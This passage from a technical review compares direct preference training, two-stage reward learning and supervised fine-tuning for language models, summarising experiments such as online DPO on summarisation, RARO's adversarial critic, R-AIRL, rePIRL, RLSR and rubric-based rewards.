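which is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in answer y. The direct route looks for the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the expert's choices under the Bradley-Terry model. The two-stage route first looks for the reward r̂ that best predicts those choices. It then looks for the policy that maximises

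E[r̂(x, y)] + H(π)

where H(π) is the policy's entropy. As in the maximum-entropy model of demonstrations, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp r̂(x, y).

Suppose the reward model can represent the implicit reward of every policy the language model can represent, and no other rewards. Both routes then fit the same set of functions to the same data with the same loss, so they find the same best function. If the direct route finds the policy π̂, the reward model finds r̂ = log π̂, and the second stage converts r̂ back into exp(log π̂) = π̂. For example, if π̂ gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, and the best policy for these rewards gives the answers their original probabilities.

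The proof also assumes perfect optimisation in both stages. With a reference policy, the result still holds if the language model can represent the policies that, among all possible policies, would best fit the comparisons with and without the reference term. The proof applies to any number of comparisons, whichever answers they cover. When several policies fit the comparisons equally well, the theorem guarantees only that both routes have the same set of best policies, so training may still produce a different policy from that set by each route.

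Swamy and colleagues prove a related result for demonstrations. SPIN, a 2024 method, treats each example answer as preferable to one the policy has just written. In its simplest (linear) version, the expected update is identical to that of supervised fine-tuning. The policy's own answers contribute the average of ∇ log π over samples from π, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Here too, sampling takes computation but doesn't change the average update.

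### Two routes to a summary

To find out which assumption fails in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts in at most 53 tokens. The policies and reward models started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same set of about 93,000 human comparisons. Both routes also used the DPO loss, so they differed only in the pairs used to train the policy. In the two-stage route, which used online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair.

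GPT-4o then compared the results with human-written summaries. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won, averaged over three training runs. The figures come from the version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to ICLR 2026.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | – |
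| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The two-stage method scored about six points higher for both models when it started from the fine-tuned model and took the same number of training steps. It could also improve a policy that had already been trained directly on the comparisons. For the smaller model, this added almost ten points without more human judgements, while a second pass of ordinary DPO added 2.5.

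The 2025 version of the paper also reports results with smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons. The two-stage route stayed 10 to 12 points ahead throughout, compared with six points in the table, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Chance also affects these results, since a win rate near 50% on the 600 posts used here has a standard error of about two points.

The two-stage policies might have learned only to produce responses that GPT-4o rates highly, so the researchers also calculated how well the smaller model's policies met the training objective, which combines the fit to the comparisons with a KL penalty. Online DPO improved this objective too.

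### Five other explanations

**Fresh samples might be valuable in themselves.** Yunhao Tang and colleagues concluded this in 2024 after rejecting several alternatives. Swamy and colleagues object that this conclusion does not explain how the samples help, since the labels come from a model trained on the old data. In principle, a program could calculate the best policy for a known reward without drawing any samples. But nobody can do that calculation for a real language model, so sampling could still matter as a practical way to search for a good policy.

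**Direct training might fail to stay near the reference policy.** *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO needs comparisons with much broader coverage than two-stage training does. The KL distance is an average over the answers the policy generates. A method that uses only recorded answers can control this distance only if the records cover everything the policy might generate. Otherwise, probability can move unnoticed to answers that nobody compared, as in preference displacement.

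Swamy and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote that earlier paper, accept coverage as only part of the explanation. In earlier experiments, adding an explicit KL penalty, measured on fresh samples, narrowed DPO's gap without closing it. SimPO, a direct method with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. Online methods also win on some tasks where staying near the reference policy hardly matters. A further argument, that both routes in the summary experiments used the same regulariser, is weaker. Online DPO applied the formula to answers the policy had just generated, while offline DPO applied it to old ones, and the coverage argument is about that difference.

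**Online training might be an easier optimisation problem.** Shusheng Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that direct training has more poor solutions to get stuck in, but they compared DPO with PPO, so the loss differed too. Even with the same loss and number of steps, redundant samples might make a policy easier to train, just as extra digits make a sudoku easier to solve when the original ones already determine the solution. If so, more samples should help more, but nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

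**Reward models might make better use of varied data.** The human comparisons covered summaries from many different policies. To remove this variety, the researchers built a new data set from the fine-tuned model's own summaries and had GPT-4o choose the winners. DPO now won 56.8% of comparisons and online DPO from the same starting point won 58.8%, so the gap between them shrank from six points to two. Applying online DPO to the DPO policy raised its win rate to 65.2%, which is the result *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* emphasises. The experiment is therefore evidence against variety as the whole explanation, but it also suggests that it matters a good deal which policy wrote the summaries being compared.

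**Reward models might cope better with unfamiliar answers.** In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue that online methods have an advantage when the highest-scoring answers lie outside the recorded data. This holds only if the learned reward is still informative there. Swamy and colleagues found that explicit reward models were better than the implicit rewards of policies at picking the best of up to 25 new summaries. But the explicit models also predicted held-out comparisons between familiar kinds of answers more accurately. Their better performance on new answers may therefore just follow from a better fit to familiar ones, and that better fit would still need an explanation.

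### Searching only where simple rewards lead

Swamy and colleagues keep Ng and Russell's idea but drop the requirement that there be fewer possible rewards than policies. Large neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they have the capacity for both. If a simple reward explains the comparisons, a large reward model will probably learn it, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is best for that reward. The two stages therefore search only the policies that are best for some simple reward, while direct training searches all policies.

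In the maze, a robot that has identified the customer's square can work out the rest by practising. If it breaks ties in a fixed way, only 100 of the 4⁹⁹ policies are best for some customer, and learning the reward confines the search to those 100. Direct training could do equally well if it were restricted to the same policies. Swamy and colleagues prove a general version of this, provided the language model can represent the best policy for every simple reward. But nobody knows how to impose the restriction without first learning a reward.

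This seems to conflict with the neat equation between policies and rewards behind DPO. If every policy is an implicit reward, why should one be harder to learn than the other? The answer lies in what a language model's output stands for at each token. Under the two-stage objective, the best policy chooses token a after text s with a probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), where

Q(s, a) = log Σ exp r(x, y)

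and the sum runs over every answer y that begins with s followed by a. The reward judges a finished summary. Q has to judge its first word by everything that could follow. Turning Q into a policy takes one line of arithmetic, but getting from r to Q means solving the reinforcement learning problem. DPO fits the policy, and so in effect fits Q, which can be far more complicated than r.

Experiments with networks of different sizes suggest that summaries are easier to judge than to write. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters chose among summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy almost as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model did. Enlarging the policy improved the results, but enlarging the reward model did not.

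The hypothesis also implies that the advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. The researchers ran two tests of this with the smaller model, both applying online DPO to a policy already trained with DPO.

In one test, summaries could be only two words long, so choosing the first word required almost no planning ahead. DPO won 21.9% of comparisons and online DPO won 23.2%, a gain of 1.3 points instead of almost ten. The evaluation used 6,000 posts, so a gain this small may be due to chance.

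The other test replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary that the model cannot see. Anyone who could score summaries this way without seeing the reference would have to know its text, and could then write it out. DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO scored 0.352. A second pass of ordinary DPO reached 0.358, so the first DPO score could still be improved.

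Both results fit the hypothesis, but both have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed set of comparisons covers them better, and the coverage explanation therefore also predicts a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model without access to the reference is unlikely to learn the score accurately, and an inaccurate reward model does not help, however complicated the policy is. The training pairs in that test also came from the fine-tuned model's own summaries, which had already narrowed the gap between the two routes when GPT-4o supplied the labels.

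The data, loss and starting point were carefully matched, so the experiment is convincing evidence that the ideal theorem does not describe actual training. But it covers a single task, so it cannot establish how large the advantage is elsewhere. Pythia models are small by current standards, and a 53-token summary needs little planning. GPT-4o is also an imperfect stand-in for readers, although its bias would affect the gap only if it favoured one route over the other. In the two-word test, GPT-4o wrote the summaries, chose the winners for training and judged the final result, so the test measures how well each route learned GPT-4o's preferences. If the hypothesis is right, the advantage should be larger on tasks that take many dependent steps, such as long conversations or work as an agent, but Swamy and colleagues did not test this.

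### Copying varied experts

The argument so far concerns two ways of using comparisons, but a theorem about demonstrations supports a similar conclusion without assuming that judging is easier than doing. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) consider a language model with a budget of H tokens to solve a problem. The model earns nothing until it reaches the correct answer, then one point for every remaining token. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, it earns about 400 points if it reaches the answer after 600 tokens and about 800 if it does so after 200.

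One learner receives n correct solutions from an expert and copies them. The other writes n solutions of its own without seeing the expert's, learns each one's score, and fits a verifier, which is a reward model for correctness. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across all verifiers that fit the data well. Both learners aim to match the best policy within a fixed statistical distance of the starting model.

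Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfalls are:

- at least H/√n for any method that only copies, in the worst case;
- at most H/n for the learner with a verifier.

With a budget of 10,000 tokens and 10,000 training solutions, the copier's shortfall is 100 points and the other learner's is 1 point. If the number of solutions grows in proportion to the budget, the copier's shortfall grows like √H, while the other learner's stays about constant.

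Copying does worst when the expert's solutions vary widely in how many tokens they need, as with the delivery robot's demonstrator, who sometimes takes eight moves and sometimes twelve. A copier uses up data learning how often each route occurs, including the slow ones, while a learner that can score routes doesn't need those frequencies. Setlur and colleagues prove that for such an expert there is a family of similar experts that n recordings cannot reliably tell apart, so no better copying method would avoid the loss. Kumar and colleagues' earlier analysis of critical states compared only upper bounds, which cannot rule out a better cloning method.

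The verifier's guarantee requires anti-concentration, which means the starting model must have a reasonable chance, at least some constant c, of writing a solution that beats its average by a clear margin. The bound is inversely proportional to c. If the model always writes the same mediocre solution, the verifier has nothing better to choose. The set of possible verifiers must also include the correct one.

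Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters roughly met these conditions on the MATH benchmark of competition problems, where about a quarter of correct solutions cleared the margin. With 16,384 training samples, best-of-n with a learned verifier matched the accuracy of a fine-tuned copier using an eighth of the tokens. But copying did better on the problems whose solutions varied least, where the copier had a consistent pattern to learn and the verifier still made mistakes.

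Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their door-opening robot, because good demonstrations vary when doors look alike but open in different ways. They also prove that using a verifier to choose among the robot's proposed actions helps whenever the verifier is right more than half the time and its errors are independent of the proposals.

### The dispute over direct training

Published comparisons of direct and two-stage training disagree. Tajwar and colleagues note that some experiments found online reinforcement learning important, while others found offline or even purely supervised methods sufficient. Some of the disagreement probably comes from tuning. Swamy and colleagues tuned DPO extensively, found that an unusually low learning rate worked much better, and scored significantly higher with it than earlier papers had. A comparison with a poorly tuned DPO therefore exaggerates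 the benefit of a reward model. The source of the answers matters too. A well-tuned DPO run on the starting model's own summaries came within two points of the two-stage method, and some developers may reasonably accept that gap for a simpler procedure.

Tajwar and colleagues group methods by how they change the probabilities of answers rather than by whether they use a reward model. Supervised training on preferred answers raises the probability of each one and tends to spread the policy over all of them. A method with a negative gradient also lowers the probability of rejected answers. Negative gradients and training on the policy's own samples both make the objective mode-seeking, so the policy concentrates on some of the best answers instead of covering everything in the data. In their account, DPO uses only the negative gradient, while online DPO also trains on the policy's own samples.

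More recently, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) argued that among the many policies that can solve a new task, reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples tends towards the one with the smallest KL distance from the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01. Reinforcing whichever correct answer it happens to write leads to about 0.9 and 0.1, a KL distance of 2.3. Fine-tuning on examples that all use the rarer answer leads to 0 and 1, a distance of 4.6, although both policies are always right. This explains why a model trained with reinforcement learning keeps more of its earlier abilities, but it does not by itself explain why the model's summaries should be better.

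Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge the generation-verification explanation most directly in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. They agree that implicit rewards often rank answers less accurately than explicit ones, but they prove that a policy can rank answers perfectly through its implicit reward without learning to write good ones. Giving every correct answer an implicit reward at least δ above every incorrect one requires the total probability of correct answers to rise by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ/β = 5, this factor is about 148, so a model that initially wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts might still do so only 148 times in a billion.

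They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Checking such a trip is easy, but no fast general method of finding one is known. A language model with a billion parameters learned to tell valid trips from invalid ones in unseen networks with 99.3% accuracy through its implicit reward, but it wrote no valid trips itself. An explicit reward model reached 98.0% accuracy.

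Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to implicit rewards' dependence on specific wording. An explicit reward model scores an answer from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward is a sum over specific tokens, so raising it for one phrase may lower it for another that means the same. In one experiment, both kinds of model learned to prefer four phrases expressing agreement to four expressing disagreement. When tested on paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models were right only 2% of the time. Explicit rewards were also more accurate on paraphrases and translations in more realistic tests with six models. But when models trained on general chat judged maths or code, implicit rewards did as well or better.

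This undermines the claim that an implicit reward ranks poorly because it has to learn something as complicated as writing, but it does not undermine the two-stage method. A policy's new summaries of a familiar post mostly reword familiar content, and explicit rewards have the advantage on new wordings. The round-trip experiment also shows why a second stage might be useful, since direct training left the model able to recognise good answers that it could not produce. Reinforcement learning could use that ability, but only if the model occasionally wrote a valid trip to reinforce.

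## Learned rewards against supervised fine-tuning in language models

Developers of language models have compared supervised fine-tuning with training on a learned reward since 2020, and training on a learned reward has usually produced better results. In the early comparisons, though, it also used thousands of human judgements that supervised fine-tuning did not. Since late 2025, several groups have tried a stricter test that starts from expert answers alone.

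### Summaries and instructions

In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes how they trained an initial model on human-written summaries, collected human comparisons between pairs of summaries, fitted a reward model to the comparisons, and fine-tuned the initial model to earn a high reward. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), they used PPO with a KL penalty, and human judges preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. The fine-tuned model also clearly outperformed much larger models that had only imitated such references.

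By this measure, the system beat both the clone and the demonstrators. But the demonstrators were Reddit users summarising their own posts, and a NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) called such references "usually noisy", so the result doesn't show that the model is better than a skilled summariser. The model did generalise to news articles, for which it had received no human feedback. Labellers rated the news summaries from 1 to 7, and after OpenAI controlled for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter version scored higher than the human-written references.

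InstructGPT applied the same steps to general instructions. Long Ouyang and colleagues, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They measured how often labellers preferred the answers of each of the other models to those of the largest model after supervised fine-tuning.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) uses these judgements to estimate the value of each stage separately. Supervised fine-tuning improved the answers more than a 30-fold increase in pre-training compute would have, although it used only about 0.1% as much compute as pre-training. Adding the learned reward improved them more than a further 130-fold increase would have. The two factors are roughly the ratios between the model sizes (175 to 6 and 175 to 1.3 billion parameters),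 so they are lower limits set by the models available. However, InstructGPT improved little or not at all on GPT-3 on many standard language benchmarks.

Ouyang and colleagues also report that labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. GPT-3 had neither supervised fine-tuning nor training on a learned reward, so these figures combine the effects of both.

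Even the fine-tuned baseline had less information than InstructGPT, which was also trained on human comparisons and further prompts. The experiment shows that collecting comparisons and training on them is worthwhile, but part of the gain may come from the extra information rather than from the reward model. Swamy and colleagues separated the two effects by giving the same comparisons to DPO and to the two-stage method, which still performed better. Another way to separate them is to give neither method any comparisons.

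### A critic trained on expert answers

The simplest form of SPIN, which ranks expert answers above the model's own, gives the same average update as supervised fine-tuning, so it isn't obvious that a reward learned only from expert answers should help.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, point to something that ordinary fine-tuning leaves out. Expert answers rarely include the thinking behind them. A model that reasons before it answers can reach the expert's answer a to question q through many different chains of reasoning z, so the probability of the answer is

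π(a|q) = Σ π(a, z|q)

where the sum runs over all possible chains. Nobody can compute this sum for a long chain, so developers usually train the model to give the answer straight away. A reward for the answer avoids the problem. The model can write any reasoning it likes, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever reasoning tends to produce answers with a high reward.

Their method, RARO, gets this reward from a critic. Like GAIL's discriminator, the critic learns to tell the expert's work from the policy's, but it is a language model that reasons about two answers side by side. Training repeats these steps:

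1. The policy reads a question, reasons, and writes several answers.
2. The critic reads the question with one of these answers and the expert's answer. It names the one it takes to be the expert's, or calls a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 point for finding the expert's answer, nothing for choosing the policy's, and a fixed amount in between for a tie.
4. The policy earns 1 point if the critic takes its answer for the expert's, nothing if the critic finds the expert's, and its own fixed amount for a tie.
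5. GRPO updates both at once, since the same network plays both parts.

In the first rounds, the policy's answers contain crude mistakes that the critic can easily detect. The policy gets a higher reward by avoiding these mistakes, so the critic then has to detect subtler differences. The policy learns to reduce those too, although neither the policy nor the critic is told what makes an answer good.

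The critic's tie reward determines how confident it must be to pick an answer. If a tie is worth 0.55 points, the critic scores best by calling one whenever its chance of picking the expert's answer is below 55%. In the maths tests, tie rewards between 0.52 and 0.60 worked about equally well.

### How the game breaks down

An earlier design showed the critic one answer at a time. As the policy approached the expert's level, the critic's judgments, and therefore the policy's rewards, became random. GRPO then reinforced whichever answers happened to get high rewards, and training became unstable. When the critic instead compares pairs of answers and can call a tie, a policy that matches the expert gets the same tie reward for every answer. All the advantages are then zero, so the policy stops changing.

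If the critic trains only on the latest answers, it may also lose the ability to recognise faults that the policy stopped producing long ago, and the policy can then score higher by producing them again. Cai and colleagues therefore keep all earlier pairs and mix some of them into each round.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method solved 41.3% of a set of maths problems. Removing or changing one part at a time lowered this to 38.6% without ties, 36.9% with a critic that saw one answer at a time, 35.9% with a critic that didn't reason, and 35.4% without the store of old pairs. Supervised fine-tuning solved 35.7%, so the method's advantage over imitation disappears without some of these parts.

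Rewarding every token separately can also destabilise such a game. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a related critic to score reasoning only at the end, every 15 tokens, or at every token. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, a model with seven billion parameters reached 85.8% when rewarded only at the end and 38.4% when rewarded at every token, compared with 70.1% for supervised fine-tuning. Fanconi and colleagues suggest that scoring every token multiplies the critic's mistakes and makes the policy's rewards noisy.

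### How much the critic added

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks with Qwen2.5 models. In Countdown, the model has to combine four whole numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a broad collection of maths problems. In the poetry task, GPT-5 compared each poem with an expert's poem for the same prompt. The last column gives results for models trained with a program that checks the answer. All figures are percentages.

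| Task and model size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Answer check as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

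RARO beat supervised fine-tuning on every task. It closed about 80% of the gap between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with an answer checker on Countdown, and between 37% and 64% on DeepMath. This fits the idea that learned rewards help most when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Checking that a Countdown expression equals 24 is trivial, while checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem again. In poetry, RARO still fell short of the expert, whose poem GPT-5 chose over the model's three times out of four.

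Much of RARO's gain depends on allowing enough tokens for reasoning. With a limit of 256 tokens, RARO solved 33.1% of Countdown problems, fewer than fine-tuning's 40.7%. With 4,096 tokens it solved 61.3%, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7% whatever the limit. The fair comparison in this setting is with imitation that also includes reasoning. Cai and colleagues tested this by having the untrained model write an explanation for each expert answer, then training it to reproduce both. This reached 48.6% on DeepMath with the largest model, better than plain fine-tuning but well short of RARO, and only 12.5% on Countdown. However, the explanations came from a weak model, and an expert's own reasoning would have been a stronger baseline.

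### Inferred rewards and answer checks

An answer key for maths or a set of unit tests for code can score an answer without inferring what an expert wants. Reinforcement learning with such checks has been very successful, which is strong evidence that training by trial and error works when the reward is right, but no evidence that a program can infer the right reward from expert data. Several methods that learn from demonstrations also use such checks, so interpreting their results requires separating the effect of the checks from the effect of the demonstrations.

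R-AIRL, the method of Fanconi and colleagues, trains a critic on good and bad examples of reasoning. The expert's reasoning counts as good, and the same reasoning with an error inserted counts as bad. The policy's own reasoning counts as good if it ends in the expert's answer and as bad otherwise. When the expert is right, this last rule is equivalent to checking against an answer key. That is legitimate because the demonstrations contain the answers, but the rule would be useless for tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing a poem.

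Both methods learned from the experts' full reasoning, which makes this a fairer test of imitation than one that used only their final answers. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, using the reward given at the end of the reasoning. MMLU-Pro consists mainly of science questions and MedReason of clinical ones.

| Benchmark and method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
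|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, fine-tuning | 70.1 | 66.6 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K, R-AIRL | 85.8 | 80.6 | 90.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, fine-tuning | 48.1 | 47.2 | 53.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, R-AIRL | 48.5 | 43.3 | 55.6 |
| MedReason, fine-tuning | 65.4 | 79.5 | 67.4 |
| MedReason, R-AIRL | 67.1 | 77.6 | 68.9 |

R-AIRL scored higher in seven of the nine cases. But each figure has a margin of error of about two points, and only the three gains on GSM8K and one loss, Llama's on MMLU-Pro, clearly exceed it. So the two methods were about equal on the science and clinical questions.

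The learned reward was also used to choose among 16 answers from the same policy, which gave higher accuracy than a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the policy that the token-by-token reward had damaged, so that gain mostly made up for harm the same method had caused.

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert, which wrote four solutions to each of 7,000 maths problems and 7,000 coding problems. The method alternates between training a reward for each reasoning step and training the policy. In the main experiments, the policy's reward also included a check of the final answer, weighted 10 to 20 times as heavily as the learned reward.

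With Qwen2.5-3B, imitation averaged 20.6% on five maths benchmarks and the full method averaged 33.5%. Reinforcement learning with the answer check alone reached 31.7%, so the check explains most of the lead. Most of the remaining 1.8 points came from the AIME 2024 competition, where the score rose from 3.3% to 10%, or from one problem to three out of 30. Coding provides stronger evidence for the learned reward, which added 3.6 points to the check for this model and 4.3 for Qwen3-4B.

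Wu and colleagues also removed the answer check from the policy's reward. Qwen2.5-3B's score on the benchmark MATH-500 then rose from 46% to about 60%, compared with 52% for imitation and 64% for the answer check alone. This result best supports inferring a reward from the expert's solutions. However, their standard algorithm sorts the reward model's training answers by correctness, so the inferred reward may still depend partly on the check.

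RARO has no programmed check, but in maths it comes close to having one, because the critic can't tell the policy's final answer from the expert's when the two are identical. Poems have no final answer to match, so they are the clearest test of an inferred reward among these tasks, though also the hardest to score.

### Rewards taken from existing models

Training a separate critic takes a lot of compute, and two groups found ways to do without one. One of the methods, *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025), uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the human-written answer. A paraphrase of the expert's answer therefore scores well, whereas fine-tuning would treat every changed word as an error. Since the reward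 is not fitted to the expert data, the method is closer to loose imitation than to inferring a goal.

The RLSR experiments covered three base models and two data sets, with 100,000 training examples from each data set. With the smaller of two embedding models, RLSR beat supervised fine-tuning on 9 to 16 of 18 benchmarks, depending on the model and the data. But fine-tuning did better in four of the six comparisons on IFEval, which tests explicit instructions such as a minimum number of words. In the worst case for RLSR, Llama scored 20.6%, compared with 58.4% after fine-tuning. An embedding captures what an answer is about much better than whether it has the required number of paragraphs.

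Supervised fine-tuning followed by RLSR often worked best. On IFEval, Qwen2.5-32B scored 68.2% after fine-tuning alone on one data set, 65.5% after RLSR alone with the larger embedding model, and 81.5% after both.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, take the reward from the fine-tuned model itself. They prove that fine-tuning on expert answers is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuned model already contains a reward for each token. Apart from shaping terms, this reward is the logarithm of the token's probability. Used directly, it favours short answers, because each further token can only lower the total. They therefore subtract the same quantity for a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

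r̂(s, a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

A token whose probability doubled in the second half of fine-tuning gets a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, and one whose probability halved gets −0.69. In an example about overtime pay, the researchers changed a multiplier in a correct solution from 1.2 to 2.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for the surrounding tokens hardly changed.

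GPT-4o preferred the policies trained on this reward to the fine-tuned ones in 55% to 67% of comparisons, across four models and three sets of prompts. Without the halfway model, the figure fell to between 40% and 51%. When the whole reward came at the end of the answer, one model, Mistral 7B, did slightly worse than it did with fine-tuning.

The reward contains nothing about the expert that fine-tuning had not already found, so the gain needs another explanation. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests one. If the penalty ties the policy to the fine-tuned model, the best policy has probabilities proportional to

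π_SFT × (π_SFT/π_half)^(1/β)

Suppose an answer's probability rose from 10% to 20% in the second half of fine-tuning, while all the others shrank in proportion. At β = 1, reinforcement learning would raise it again, to 36%. The method thus pushes the model further in the direction fine-tuning was moving it, much as T-REX learned from attempts ranked by when the agent produced them. This helps as long as the direction is right. Li and colleagues show that the true return is guaranteed to improve if the learned return rises by more than 2H times the largest reward error, where H is the number of tokens. For an answer of 500 tokens and errors of up to 0.01, the learned return would have to rise by more than 10, so the guarantee is hard to use in practice.

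A reward model can also bring in knowledge from other training data. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on text from many language models to recognise whether two answers came from the same one. They then adjusted it with human rankings and used it to score how closely a policy's answers resembled reference answers. The 8-billion-parameter InternLM3 averaged 56.4% on 20 benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning and 63.2% after reinforcement learning with the same prompts and references. A larger and a smaller Qwen model gained 4.7 and 6.2 points in the same comparison.

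The researchers' own tests show that this comparison did not use equal amounts of data. An ordinary reward model, trained on the same human rankings but without the first stage or access to the references, brought InternLM3 to 59.7%. About half of the advantage over fine-tuning could therefore be obtained without the expert answers.

### Criteria written by professionals

Experts can also write down what a good answer must contain. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a fever in a two-month-old baby. A doctor might award five points for urging immediate medical assessment and two for asking about other symptoms, and deduct five for recommending aspirin. A language model marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the score divided by the maximum. An answer that only urges immediate assessment earns 5/7, however it is worded. Fine-tuning on the doctor's own reply would instead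 raise the probability of that reply, including its incidental phrases.

Such a list is called a rubric. It differs from an inferred reward because the doctor states the goal, and from a unit test because deciding whether an answer meets a criterion still takes judgement. A rubric covers only what its writer thought of, so if the doctor forgets to penalise dangerous doses, the reward won't discourage the policy from recommending them.

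How to interpret the results depends on who wrote the rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2026 method described by Cai and colleagues, a strong language model writes the criteria in advance and another applies them. Its results are evidence about how well language models can specify a task, and only indirect evidence about the value of professional judgement. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark, uses criteria written by physicians, but Cai and colleagues note that benchmarks of this kind have no official training data.

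A useful comparison of learned rewards with supervised fine-tuning would give both methods the same amount of doctors' time. One group of doctors would write answers for fine-tuning, another would write criteria for the reward, and other doctors would judge the resulting models without knowing which was which. If the training criteria also served as the test, a model could score highly without giving better advice. The comparison would also need a third model, trained on a reward inferred from the first group's answers, because a win for the model trained on written criteria would show only that doctors can describe good advice.

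### Damage from fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning was often a weak baseline in these experiments because it made the model worse than before training. On DeepMath, the largest Qwen model that Cai and colleagues tested fell from 44.2% to 42.3%. In Wu and colleagues' maths tests, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 28.4% to 20.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, did worse after fine-tuning on 14 of 18 benchmarks. Its GSM8K score was 81.5% before training, 73.5% after fine-tuning and 83.2% after RLSR, so most of RLSR's 9.7-point lead over fine-tuning came from the drop that fine-tuning caused.

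This pattern fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model. It also explains why imitation only sometimes helps as a first stage. On IFEval, where fine-tuning improved the models, adding RLSR improved them further. On maths, Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning with an answer check lowered Qwen2.5-3B's average from 31.7% to 25.7%. Avoiding damage is useful in practice, but it is a smaller achievement than inferring what the expert values and then doing better.

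Some of the damage may come from how Wang and colleagues ran the supervised fine-tuning. They tuned RLSR's learning rate for stability and chose a different value for each of the two model families, but used a single rate, 10 to 30 times higher, for all the supervised fine-tuning runs. The two methods don't need the same rate, but a baseline with less learning-rate tuning is easier to beat.

### Compute, length and the choice of judge

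Reinforcement learning also uses more computation. RLSR generates eight answers per prompt, or 800,000 for one pass through 100,000 examples, while fine-tuning generates none. Wu and colleagues needed 13.3 hours to train one model on maths, compared with nine hours for reinforcement learning with the answer check alone. More passes over the same demonstrations might not help the fine-tuned model, so a fairer comparison would let it use the extra computation to write several answers and pick one.

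AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers, can correct win rates for length because judges may favour longer answers. RLSR's answers were often shorter, so the correction helped it. For Qwen2.5-32B on one data set, RLSR with the smaller embedding model had a corrected win rate of 19.1%, compared with 14.1% for fine-tuning. Without the correction, fine-tuning was slightly ahead, by 10.9% to 10.3%, so which method did better depends on how much the reader values brevity.

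Automatic judges may also favour the same features as the reward. Li and colleagues trained on Open-Orca, a collection of example answers written by GPT models, and their reward pushes the policy further towards the style of those answers. GPT-4o then judged the results. If it favours text that resembles its own, that bias could produce the same win rates as a real improvement. The risk is smaller for RARO's poems because the Qwen-based critic and the GPT-5 judge come from different developers, though language models' judgements of poetry may still be closer to each other's than to people's. Maths and coding benchmarks need no such judge, but they measure tasks whose answers can be checked, where an inferred reward is least needed.

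## When optimising the learned reward makes behaviour worse

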